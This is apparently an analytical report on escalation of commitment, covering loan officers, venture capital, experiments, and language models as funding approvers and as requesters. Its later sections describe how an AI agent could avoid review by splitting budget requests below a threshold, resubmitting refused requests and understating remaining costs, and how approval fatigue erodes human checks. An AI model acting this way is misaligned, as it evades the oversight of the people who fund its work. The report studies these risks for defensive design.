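Officers had probably been hiding bad news to protect their careers. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer firms. If the successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers could report bad news in their first six months without penalty. The approaching change had no effect on the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less need to prove themselves.

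Self-justification does not easily explain this. An approaching handover would give officers a strong reason to disclose problems they had been hiding, but little reason to abandon a sincere belief in a borrower. The results also count against the idea that newcomers exaggerate losses, at least at this bank, because incoming and outgoing officers' ratings predicted default equally well.

The officers were partly requesters, since they recommended the loans and supplied the risk estimates the bank relied on. Replacing them on a schedule therefore improved the bank's information, which replacing the final approver might not do. As the third year ended, the bank's lending followed the ratings more closely. Its average lending to the firms also rose relative to that of other banks, so more honest reporting did not simply mean less credit.

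### Safeguards that officers can avoid

American banking standards require certain state-chartered banks to have an independent, ongoing review of their loans. Community Banking Connections' *The Importance of Loan Risk Rating Systems* explains that riskier loans go on a "watch list" to be monitored more often and more thoroughly. This system seems well suited to stopping escalation, but it can work only after someone rates the loan as risky.

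In *Banking on commitment*, a study of commercial lending decisions, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation. But some decision makers resisted downgrading borrowers when a downgrade would lead the organisation to intervene, and then escalated their commitment to those borrowers. The researchers call this "intervention avoidance". American weapons managers are suspected of similar behaviour, keeping cost growth just below the level that triggers a review.

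How much harm this does depends on how many people avoid the safeguard. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers to whom it should stop lending, and without any review its officers would stop lending to 30. With a review, the bank stops lending to 60 per cent of those whose officers downgrade them, but to only 10 per cent of the rest, because their officers are now defending a false rating. If officers downgrade a share d of the 100, the number stopped is

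60d + 10(1 − d) = 10 + 50d.

This is more than 30 only if d exceeds 0.4. With these invented figures, the review would be worse than no review if officers downgraded fewer than 40 of the bad borrowers. McNamara and colleagues found less escalation with monitoring, so officers at the bank they studied apparently downgraded enough bad borrowers for the review to help. A bank could also use missed payments or the computer's rating to trigger the review, instead of the officer's downgrade, although neither would capture everything the officer knows.

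Personal ties can make it harder to stop lending, whatever the formal system. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* compared small Texas banks from 1994 to 2002 and found that those in smaller counties escalated more on bad loans than those in larger counties. The suggested cause is relationship banking, in which a bank relies on long acquaintance with its borrowers. But a banker who has known a shopkeeper for 20 years may also have good reasons for patience that don't appear in the accounts. Moving the loan to a banker who doesn't know the shopkeeper would remove both the attachment and that knowledge.

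### Venture capital partners

Venture capital firms have more reason than most approvers to cut off weak investments, because they profit from choosing well. Yet Guler found that they became less likely to stop funding a company as rounds accumulated and expected returns declined.

Those declining returns don't quite prove that the decisions were bad. Later rounds usually carry less risk, so investors may reasonably accept a lower return on them, and a return can fall a long way before the next payment stops being worthwhile. However, Guler also drew on a qualitative study of how firms decide, and suggests that safeguards against individual bias can create internal politics. If partners vote on one another's investments, for example, each has a reason to spare a colleague's failing company in the hope of the same treatment later.

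Venture firms also seem to differ most in their skill at stopping investments. Guler's *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance* found that they differed significantly in their ability to end failing investments, but not in their ability to manage successful ones. Firms that were good at ending failing ones performed better in the long run, and tended to have more investment experience and fewer spare resources. This suggests that a tight budget may help firms stop, as people expect a new approver to do, though it would presumably also force them to drop some companies that deserved more time.

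Investors sometimes make bad follow-on investments to protect their reputation rather than because they misjudged the company. A venture capitalist writing in AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015) admits that his firm had made a few "marginal or outright bad follow-ons", mainly for this reason. The firm had given every one of its seed investments, the earliest and smallest kind, at least one further round. It deliberately kept the reputational payments small and tried to measure what they were worth. If founders prefer investors who stand by them, such payments bring a real future benefit, and counting it is consistent with the rule on cost to complete.

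### Experiments on responsibility and blame

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested two common pieces of advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. One was to separate the first decision from later ones, and the other was to reassure whoever made the first decision so that they would have less need to defend it.

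The employees imagined running a division that had authorised $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. They could stop and save the remaining $40,000, or spend it for a 20 per cent chance of earning back the whole $100,000. Continuing would cost $40,000 and return $20,000 on average, so stopping was the better choice under the rule on cost to complete.

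Half of the employees read that they had authorised the money themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. The scenario then described the judgement behind the spending as either good or poor.

| Who authorised the money | Continued after praise | Continued after blame |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

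Overall, 50 per cent of those responsible for the first decision continued, compared with 45 per cent of the others, so changing the approver made little difference. Reassurance had the opposite of its intended effect. Barton and colleagues concluded that firms might do better to keep the original decision makers and frame disappointing results negatively.

That advice looks risky given the evidence from Argentina. In the experiment, everyone already knew the project was in trouble, so blame could only affect what happened next. In a bank, the officer often finds out first and has a reason to tell nobody, to avoid being blamed. The experiment was also hypothetical, and some managers may have been thinking of the $1 million sale, which would make a 20 per cent chance look much more attractive than the stated payoff did.

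The benefit of a new approver may not last. In a 2022 replication that FORRT lists as mixed, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and found no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first of their two experiments. The effect could plausibly fade, because a successor who approves one more tranche then has their own decision to defend. With ten tranches, replacing the approver once might help with only one of them.

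Successors may also become attached to their predecessors' decisions. After the experiments in which students escalated on behalf of a stranger they had tried to understand, Gunia and colleagues recommended bringing in true outsiders. They give the example of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, his fellow Democrat and former running mate, and had increased the number to 537,000 near the end of his presidency. Johnson had many other reasons for the war, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

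A different remedy leaves the approver in place and changes what they must answer for. Under outcome accountability, superiors judge people by results. Under process accountability, they judge how people reached the decision, so an approver can stop a project without having to show that the first investment succeeded. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in *Deescalation strategies* (1992) that process accountability reduced escalation. In 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the experiment, keeping the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, and did not reproduce the effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability, but the replication as a whole still failed. The idea remains sensible, and it may work better in organisations where superiors control pay and promotion, but it no longer has good experimental support.

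### When the project deserved to continue

Most of these experiments involve a failing project, so stopping always looks like the right choice. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* used a card game in which continuing was sometimes right. In two of its three experiments, players had 150 points for each hand. The first investment took 50 points and the second took 100, and players who won received 300. A player who stopped before the second investment kept 100 points, while one who continued could expect 300(1 − p), where p was the chance of losing. Continuing was the better choice whenever p was below two-thirds.

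Players earned real money. They continued too often with bad hands when they had made the first investment themselves, and gave up too many good hands when a computer had made it. They were more willing to continue after their own choice than after the choice of a computer they knew had played the odds correctly, even after the researchers accounted for which hands each player had liked at the outset. The three experiments had only 180 participants in total, though each person played at least 90 hands. Negrini and colleagues, who also used real money, had found no effect of responsibility.

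*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, a preregistered repetition of Staw's experiment, supports the same conclusion as the card game. After bad results, people who had chosen a division gave it $1.4 million more than people who had inherited it, but the difference was $2.5 million after good results. This is consistent with the argument in *Preference-based escalation* that responsibility has an effect because people prefer what they chose. If so, a new approver would be more willing to stop a project whether or not it was failing.

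If so, replacing the approver doesn't improve judgement. It swaps one kind of error for another, and whether that helps depends on the projects. Let b be the share that ought to end, L the average amount saved by ending one of them, and G the average amount lost by ending a project that should have continued. If a new approver is more likely to stop both kinds by the same margin, replacement pays only if

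bL > (1 − b)G.

When L and G are equal, more than half of the projects have to be bad. That may be true of projects already in serious trouble, but probably not of all the projects a firm funds.

### Why stopping can cost an approver trust

An approver may also continue funding a project because other people think better of those who do. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested this in three preregistered experiments. They recruited 3,888 people online and analysed the answers of 2,620 after excluding those who failed questions about the instructions.

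In the first experiment, 429 people read a scenario much like the radar-blank plane, in which a chief executive either finished an outclassed product or abandoned it. They rated the executive who finished it higher than the one who abandoned it for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference for ability was smaller and not quite significant. They also rated the executive who continued as funnier, which suggests that some of the effect came from a generally favourable impression rather than a judgement about trust.

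The second experiment tested these opinions with real money. Each of 602 observers could send part of a small bonus to a person who had either finished or abandoned the same project. The experimenters would triple the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Observers sent 60 per cent of their bonus to people who had continued and 47 per cent to those who had stopped, which Dorison and colleagues report as a 29 per cent difference.

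The observers seem to have been right. In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the investment decision themselves and then chose how much of the tripled money to return. Those who continued returned 35 per cent on average, and those who stopped returned 31 per cent. An observer who sent $1 would therefore have gained about 5 cents from someone who continued and lost about 7 cents on someone who stopped.

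This shows that escalation can bring a reward, but not that people escalate to get it. Participants were no more likely to continue when an observer would see their choice than when it was private. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they no longer need an audience. That is possible, but the same result would appear if reputation did not affect their decisions. The sums were also small, and nobody dealt with the same partner twice.

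The finding complicates the case for stopping, because an approver who abandons a supplier or founder halfway may lose some of their trust, and the next supplier or founder may ask the organisation for better terms. A new approver breaks no personal promise, so replacing the approver might reduce the loss of trust in the individual, though perhaps not in the organisation. Dorison and colleagues would like organisations to reward people for reconsidering costs and benefits at important decisions, but their experiments did not test such a reward.

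### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Cost when the project should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the person who reports on the project, on a date known in advance | Fairly strong, but from one bank | The successor has to learn about the project |
| Replacing the approver once a project is in trouble | Moderate in banks, mixed in experiments | The successor may stop too early |
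| Closer monitoring | Moderate, from one study of lending | Review takes time, and some people hide problems to avoid it |
| Blaming the first decision maker | Weak, from one hypothetical experiment | People report bad news late and avoid worthwhile risks |
| Judging people on how they decide | Weak since the failed replication | Probably little beyond the extra time |

Scheduled rotation comes out best because it acts on the estimates. The approver learns more about good and bad projects alike and doesn't have to become more suspicious of both. The honesty didn't last, however. Ratings at the Argentine bank grew steadily less reliable for two years before the approaching change improved them, so a project that takes most of its money in the first two years might gain nothing from a three-year schedule. Shorter terms would bring the check forward but leave each officer less time to understand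 the borrower. (Limits set in advance avoid that problem, but may end a project that is nearly complete.)

The change also has to come while stopping can still save money. In the earlier example of five requests for 40, that means by the third request.

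## Language models as approvers

Scheduled rotation seems to work on loan officers because they have careers to protect. A language model, an AI system trained on text to respond in words, has no career and no colleagues to face after cancelling a project. It may still favor continuing one, because most of its training text comes from people, who often argue for finishing what they have started.

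Barkett and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation in 6,500 trials, using four variations on Staw's investment task. The model escalated in some variations and did the reverse in others. They used a version from April 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

### One model deciding alone

The variation closest to Staw's experiment had 2,000 trials. It used his amounts of $10 million for one division and then $20 million to split between two. In half of the trials, a predecessor had made the first choice. The table shows the average second payment to the division funded first.

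| | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Model made the first decision | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| Predecessor made the first decision | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

Staw's students gave the most money to a failing division they had picked themselves, whereas o4-mini gave such a division the least. The difference between $4.65 million and $5.18 million is small in dollars but is about half a standard deviation. The division's results mattered far more, explaining 89 per cent of the variation in the payments.

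The small gap may come from something other than responsibility for the first choice. Barkett and colleagues told the model that had made the choice that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. They didn't tell this to the model that inherited the choice. They also picked the predecessor's division at random, while the model chose its own using ten years of figures. If the model usually chose the same division, the two groups also differed in which division was failing.

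Barkett and colleagues call the model's behaviour "rational divestment". Armstrong and colleagues' objection that Staw's task has no right answer applies here too. Paying three times as much after good results as after bad ones is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't the same as deciding by cost to complete. An approver who used it on the five requests for 40 might well be right to refuse the first few but wrong to refuse the last.

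### Advising, deliberating and defending a division

In another 2,000 trials the model advised a vice-president who had made the first choice alone. The vice-president proposed putting the new money either into the same division or into the other one. Barkett and colleagues labelled the first plan "escalation" and the second "rational", whatever the results of the first choice had been. These labels make sense after bad results but are doubtful after good ones, because staying with a division that has recovered is not escalation, and there is no obvious reason to move the money to the one in decline.

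| | Plan to stay with the division | Plan to switch |
|---|---|---|
| After good results | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| After bad results | 0% | 12.6% |

It is also unclear what these percentages measure, because Barkett and colleagues describe them in two ways. In places they call them support for the vice-president's plan. On that reading, the model usually favoured moving money from a successful division to a failing one, the opposite of what it did when deciding alone. Elsewhere they call them support for escalation, which presumably means support for the original division. On that reading, three of the four figures fit the model's own choices, but the model would have backed a successful division in 86 per cent of trials when the vice-president wanted to leave it and in only 6 per cent when the vice-president wanted to stay. Until somebody checks how they coded the answers, the study can't show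 whether o4-mini gives good advice.

In 500 trials, two models exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had failed. They escalated in 46.2 per cent of trials when one model had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2 per cent when they decided as peers. Both rates are surprising because o4-mini, in 500 trials alone with a failing division it had chosen itself, never gave the division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

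Some of the other numbers do not fit these rates. Barkett and colleagues give the average share of money going to the consumer division as 46.2 per cent in one group and 99.2 per cent in the other, exactly the same as the escalation rates, but as 48.7 per cent overall. Because the groups are almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 73 per cent. Barkett and colleagues also write that each group should contain about 68 cases of escalation if the arrangement made no difference. At the reported rates, that figure should be 182, and 68 is the expected number of cases without escalation. These may only be slips in the write-up. But if the labels for escalation and no escalation were swapped, the peers would have escalated in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, so the results should be recounted from the raw data before anyone relies on the finding.

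In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was declining while its rival was growing. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and the executive also faced a divorce, a child's college fees and possible job loss. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95 per cent.

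Barkett and colleagues compared the result of this variation with an even split, but not with what the same model would do for an executive without the history or the money worries. An executive with those stock options would also have a financial reason to support the division, much as Shoreham's owner had a reason to finish its plant. The researchers also prompted the model to weigh the choice as a leader confronting sunk costs. The model may therefore simply have followed the role it was given, which is a good reason not to assign such a role to a model that approves funding.

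The 2,000 trials also contain less information than answers from 2,000 people would. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 per cent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60. So at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61 and about another quarter were exactly 83.60.

### Whether models recognise the experiment

Staw's task is famous, and Barkett and colleagues kept its divisions and its dates, 1967 and 1972. A model whose training data included discussions of the experiment might avoid escalation on this task but still escalate on an unfamiliar project.

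Wording can also affect whether a model shows other biases. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of a well-known probability puzzle, but wrongly in all 500 trials of a reworded version that tested the same rule.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides the best check on whether familiarity with sunk-cost scenarios affects a model's answers. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The prompts used either textbook scenarios or invented projects, and either named the psychological effect under study or presented an ordinary business decision. Bose also varied the personality assigned to the model. In all twelve combinations, mentioning an earlier investment changed the share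 of answers in favour of continuing by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

That makes it less likely that familiarity alone explains the good results. However, Bose's prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. A model that simply followed the prompt would stop every time, with or without a sunk cost, so the test could miss a sunk-cost effect that appears in closer decisions.

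Imperatrice and colleagues found a trace of such an effect. They gave Jev an investment task from Arkes and Blumer and a reworded version, each with and without past spending. All 2,000 answers were against investing, but past spending raised the probability Jev assigned to investing from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent in the original task, and from 0 to about 9 per cent in the reworded one.

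An approver that still refuses has wasted no money, but going from 1 per cent to 6 or 7 is a six- to eightfold increase in the odds of investing. If the same increase applied to a project that Jev would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of funding, that probability would rise to over 85 per cent. Whether it would apply is unknown, because both versions described a project plainly not worth funding.

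### Broader tests and newer models

Simon Malberg and colleagues wrote a much larger set of tests for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), with 30,000 pairs of prompts about management decisions. The tests cover 30 biases, including escalation of commitment. The escalation prompts vary whether the manager or somebody else made the earlier decision, so they test the effect of responsibility, not the size of the sunk cost. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

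*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on a sample of these prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, the wording meant to trigger a bias lowered the average answer by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. These averages combine all 30 biases, some of which push answers in opposite directions, so they can't be used to estimate escalation.

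*CogBias* is more useful on remedies. Huang and colleagues told the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, which lowered accuracy on these judgement tasks by 4.4 points on average. Escalation was not among the five biases that improved most or the five that worsened most, so its accuracy changed by somewhere between a loss of 11.6 points and a gain of 4.5. Altering the models' internal activity directly worked better, reducing biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent across the benchmark, but it lowered Qwen's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 points.

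By contrast, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that prompting models to decide rationally reduces bias. Telling a model to ignore sunk costs may therefore help, but an organisation would have to check this with its own model and prompts. Bini and colleagues also found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, so it is risky to assume that newer models will escalate as little as o4-mini did when deciding alone.

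The best evidence on newer models concerns effort rather than money. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps. The agents had to answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. For one question, they had to find which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials had founded. A trail through the curator's delegation led to the answer, while another through the organising committee led nowhere.

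Xiao and Yu started agents with a record of either ten searches along the dead-end trail or irrelevant searches of the same length and format. They then checked whether any of the agent's own searches mainly returned documents from a productive route. Eight of the nine models switched to such a route less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. The drop was 5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

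This looks like escalation, but it could happen without an aversion to wasting effort. After ten searches about the organising committee, the record is full of names that prompt more searches about it. An approver who reads a long file of requests might have the same problem if the file contains many reasons to continue and few alternatives.

Xiao and Yu also described identical past work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in any model. This is evidence against self-justification, and it suggests that a new model wouldn't help much if it received the same file. Giving the new model only the current figures might help more, but would also hide the past estimates that reveal a requester's errors.

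*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players collect animals by accepting a long series of offers, one at a time, and can persist with a goal they would do better to abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while persistence in other models ranged from extremely low to extremely high. However, the game has no requester, and nobody supplies an estimate that might be wrong.

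### Models as advisers to people

A model could also give advice and leave the decision to a person. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) asked them to imagine that they had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting and that a library then offered a better room for free. Half were told that they had paid a non-refundable $300 fee. The others were told that they had paid a $30 deposit and would owe another $270 on the day.

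Among people who answered without consulting a model, those who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel. The gap was 16 points among people who had to consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. Its advice was that the library was better regardless of how much the club had already spent.

The 29 points are not a pure sunk-cost effect, because the cost to complete also differed. Keeping the hotel required no further spending in one case and $270 in the other. Anyone with a private reason to prefer the hotel, such as doubts about the library's new service, could sensibly have kept it in the first case and given it up in the second.

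Of the people who started, 70 per cent finished in the group that had to consult the model, compared with 94 per cent in the group without one. Those who finished looked similar in both groups, but the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed. If impatient people are also more prone to the sunk-cost effect, their departure would explain part of the improvement.

Direct advice seems to have mattered more than the chance to reflect. BIT found no significant reduction in the sunk-cost effect among people who could choose whether to consult the model, or among those whose model only encouraged them to think, without giving answers. When all the participants later decided without help whether to see a badly reviewed film, those who had used a model showed no smaller a sunk-cost effect than the rest. An organisation that wanted the benefit to last would therefore have to supply the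 advice with every request.

It would also have to trust the advice. In another BIT scenario, about magazine subscriptions, the same model made people more susceptible to a misleading option. The hotel problem was easy for the model because the scenario stated that the library was better and free. A model advising on a real tranche would usually depend on the requester's estimate of the cost to complete.

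### A test with successive tranches

No published experiment appears to have had a language model approve one tranche after another. In Barkett and colleagues' four studies, the model made at most two investment decisions per trial.

A good test would start by separating past spending from the prospects of the project. Each case would give the approver the value of the finished project, V, the cost to complete, R, the amount already spent, S, and the number of earlier approvals, n. A contractor would have guaranteed R at a fixed price, so that past spending said nothing about it. V and R would often be close, since a hopeless project can hide an effect. S and n would vary independently, so that $160 million might have gone out in two tranches or in eight. The experimenter could then fit the equation

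log odds of approval = a + b(V − R) + cS + dn.

For an approver who follows the rule on cost to complete, c and d are zero. Otherwise, c/b is the future loss the approver will accept for each dollar already spent, and d/b is the future loss accepted for each earlier approval. Suppose b is 0.10 and c is 0.02, with money measured in millions of dollars. Each $1 million already spent then offsets $200,000 of future losses. Once $160 million has been spent, the approver would be as willing to continue a project that will lose another $32 million as to fund a new one that breaks even.

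The equation takes the earlier approvals as given, so it can't show whether a requester gains by splitting a request. Testing that would require approvers to handle whole projects from the first request, including some like the earlier example of five requests for 40. Different groups of approvers would receive the same news in different forms.

| Comparison between groups | What a difference would suggest |
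|---|---|
| Requests for 40 at a time, or for the whole estimated remainder | Splitting the request affects approval |
| Requests with or without total spending and the first estimate | Approvers lose track of the total |
| Earlier approvals described as the approver's own or as someone else's | Approvers defend their own decisions |
| A full file of past requests, or an equally long file of irrelevant ones | The file itself encourages approval |
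| Estimates that are too low, or accurate ones | Approvers trust the requester too much |

Half of the projects should be worth continuing, so that an approver that refused everything would not get a perfect score. The experimenter would add the money lost on projects that should have stopped to the value lost on projects that should have continued.

The test should use several current models and invented projects, and the prompts should not mention sunk costs. It would need roughly 400 different projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50 to 60 per cent. Running one project 400 times would not be an adequate substitute, because o4-mini so often repeated the same two answers. People should judge the same projects, some alone and some with a model's advice, because a model that escalates a little could still be better than the approver it would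 replace.

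## AI agents as requesters

A company could give a department's work to one or more AI agents and let them request money as the department would. The agents might lead their approver to fund a failing project if they asked repeatedly, earlier approvals made later ones more likely, nobody tracked the total, and the company rewarded requests that understated the cost of finishing the project.

The conditions don't all have to hold. In the earlier example of five requests for 40, low estimates alone misled an approver who followed the textbook rule every time. Only the second condition, which concerns how past approvals influence the approver, could involve the sunk-cost effect.

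### How often agents ask

The most detailed public figures are for Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says people who use it spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Under its original settings, the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so a user can face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Most approvals are probably correct, because most of the commands are routine.

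Users are much stricter when the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since users may reject a plan just to ask for changes. Still, the gap is what we would expect if people examine a whole project more closely than its parts.

If each budget request has a 97 per cent chance of approval, the chance of 40 approvals in a row is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30 per cent. If the AI unit could resubmit each refused request once, with the same chance of success, only 0.09 per cent of requests would fail twice, and the chance of getting all 40 approved would rise to 96 per cent. A human department that resubmitted everything would soon annoy its approver, but an agent can resubmit in seconds, perhaps with new wording each time. The right to resubmit may therefore matter more than the number of requests.

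But these figures concern permission to act, and a user who approves a command is usually judging whether it is safe, not whether it is worth the money. Agents often spend without asking. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents using eight models worked on 500 software problems with no human intervention.

Permission requests are becoming rarer too. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The entrapment experiments suggest that people spend more under this kind of arrangement. The first condition holds for many commands, but for money the greater danger may be that agents don't have to ask.

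### Trust, habit and sunk cost

People check agents' individual actions less as they gain experience.

| Measure | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets Claude Code act without asking | About 20% among new users | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% among new users | About 9% among experienced users |
| Clearly dangerous commands that paid testers blocked | About 17% early in a session | About 5% after 50 or more requests |

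The first two rows come from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. The study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust". Blockchain News adds that the time agents spent working alone rose smoothly, even when new models came out. That suggests users were responding more to their own experience than to improvements in the models.

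This trust can be reasonable. If checking a request takes $50 of a manager's time and would prevent a $5,000 mistake, checking is worth the cost only when more than one request in 100 is bad. A long run of good results is evidence that the rate is lower than that. The rise in interruptions also suggests that experienced users are still attentive. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

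But people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Some of the change may also come from users learning where the settings are. The original settings required approval for every action, so a user who had always wanted to give the agent more independence had to change them.

The third row looks more like habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers refused it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". The approvals could also reflect trust, since testers who had just seen 50 harmless requests had some reason to expect another. But while a good record justifies checking fewer requests,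 it doesn't justify approving a dangerous one after reading it.

The testers had none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support a change in its product. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early.

There is fairly good evidence that earlier approvals make later ones more likely through habit, and suggestive evidence that they do so through trust. These studies provide no evidence of a sunk-cost effect, however, because refusing one dangerous command would not have wasted the work already done, and no tester had paid for a project.

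Companies could look for the sunk-cost effect in their own records, because two managers could have paid very different amounts for the same progress. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and could cost up to 30 times as much. But expensive runs also contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which is a sign of trouble and a good reason to stop. A temporary discount would allow a cleaner comparison, because it changes what a manager has already paid without changing the remaining work or its price.

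### Keeping track of the total

Providers charge for agents by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Their systems record tokens as the agent uses them, so a running total is available in principle. None of the usage studies above measured whether approvers see it when they decide.

A total is most useful alongside a reliable estimate of the remaining cost, which the agents are poor at providing. Bai and colleagues asked each of the eight models to inspect a problem and predict how many tokens solving it would take. All eight tended to predict too few. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so even those predictions accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation.

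An approver could not easily have corrected the estimates by looking at the task. Human experts had rated how long each problem would take a programmer, and about 7 per cent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A second model's estimate would probably be too low as well. A company with enough past projects could multiply each new estimate by the average overrun, which would correct the estimates on average but wouldn't show which project was in the most trouble.

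A separate program can do better once work is under way. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained one on past runs to predict an agent's remaining use after each step. It then computes

forecast total = spent so far + predicted remainder.

The same sum exposed the bad estimates in the example of five requests for 40, but here the second term doesn't come from the requester. The program did slightly worse on average than the best rival method before a run began, but its errors were 28 per cent smaller during a run. Ouyang and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under spending limits based on the forecasts. Compared with fixed limits, these reduced token use by 21.3 per cent while letting the same share of runs finish. No approver took part, so the replay shows that useful forecasts can be made during a run, but not that people would act on them.

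Overspending a budget for AI agents doesn't prove that a company escalated its commitment. Its staff may have found more good uses for the agents than it expected, or each task may have needed more tokens than forecast. The company could also have kept paying for tasks that were failing. Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found that they used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. They suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. The extra tokens were wasted, but this wasn't escalation, because no approver had seen bad news and decided to continue. Showing escalation would require company records of what the approver knew at each payment.

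### Forty requests for $5,000

Suppose an AI agent is rebuilding a company's customer database, which will be worth $100,000 when finished. The agent first estimates that the work will cost $80,000, but it actually costs $200,000. The company fully reviews any request above $10,000. The agent asks for $5,000 at a time, perhaps only because that covers a convenient batch of work, so it makes 40 requests and never triggers a full review.

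This is the earlier project, but with amounts in thousands of dollars and 40 smaller requests instead of five. The estimated cost to complete falls by $1,250 with each request until the 33rd, after which the estimates are accurate.

| Request | What a reviewer sees without a running total | Spent so far | Estimated cost to complete | Forecast total | Growth over first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
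| 1 | $5,000, below the threshold | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 | – |
| 3 | $5,000, below the threshold | $10,000 | $77,500 | $87,500 | 9% |
| 7 | $5,000, below the threshold | $30,000 | $72,500 | $102,500 | 28% |
| 20 | $5,000, below the threshold | $95,000 | $56,250 | $151,250 | 89% |
| 33 | $5,000, below the threshold | $160,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | 150% |
| 40 | $5,000, below the threshold | $195,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 | 150% |

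Even a careful reviewer who doesn't see the total might find nothing wrong. Each $5,000 may buy exactly the work that the request described, which gives the reviewer good reason to trust the next request. But a record of delivering each piece is very weak evidence that the whole database is worth its cost.

A reviewer who has the total and the estimates can see at the seventh request that the forecast cost has passed the value of the database. Stopping then would lose $30,000, and finishing would lose $100,000. Stopping remains the better choice up to the 20th request. From the 22nd, finishing loses less, so refusing the 33rd request because the total was high would be a mistake.

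The company could apply its $10,000 threshold to the running total instead of to each request. Every request from the third onward would then trigger a review, and after 38 reviews of the same project, the reviewer would probably be approving by habit. It seems better to hold one serious review when the forecast total rises 25 per cent above the first estimate, which happens at the seventh request. The first estimate would have to stay fixed, because resetting it would hide the growth, as it once did for American weapons programs.

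Even that trigger depends on the unit's estimates. Suppose the unit lowered its estimate by $5,000 after every payment, as if the work were going to plan. The forecast would stay at $80,000 until the 17th request, when the unit had spent its whole estimate and still hadn't finished. The reviewer would have only four more requests in which stopping was clearly the better choice. A running total therefore helps the reviewer catch careless estimates early, but not consistently misleading ones.

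### When training rewards approval

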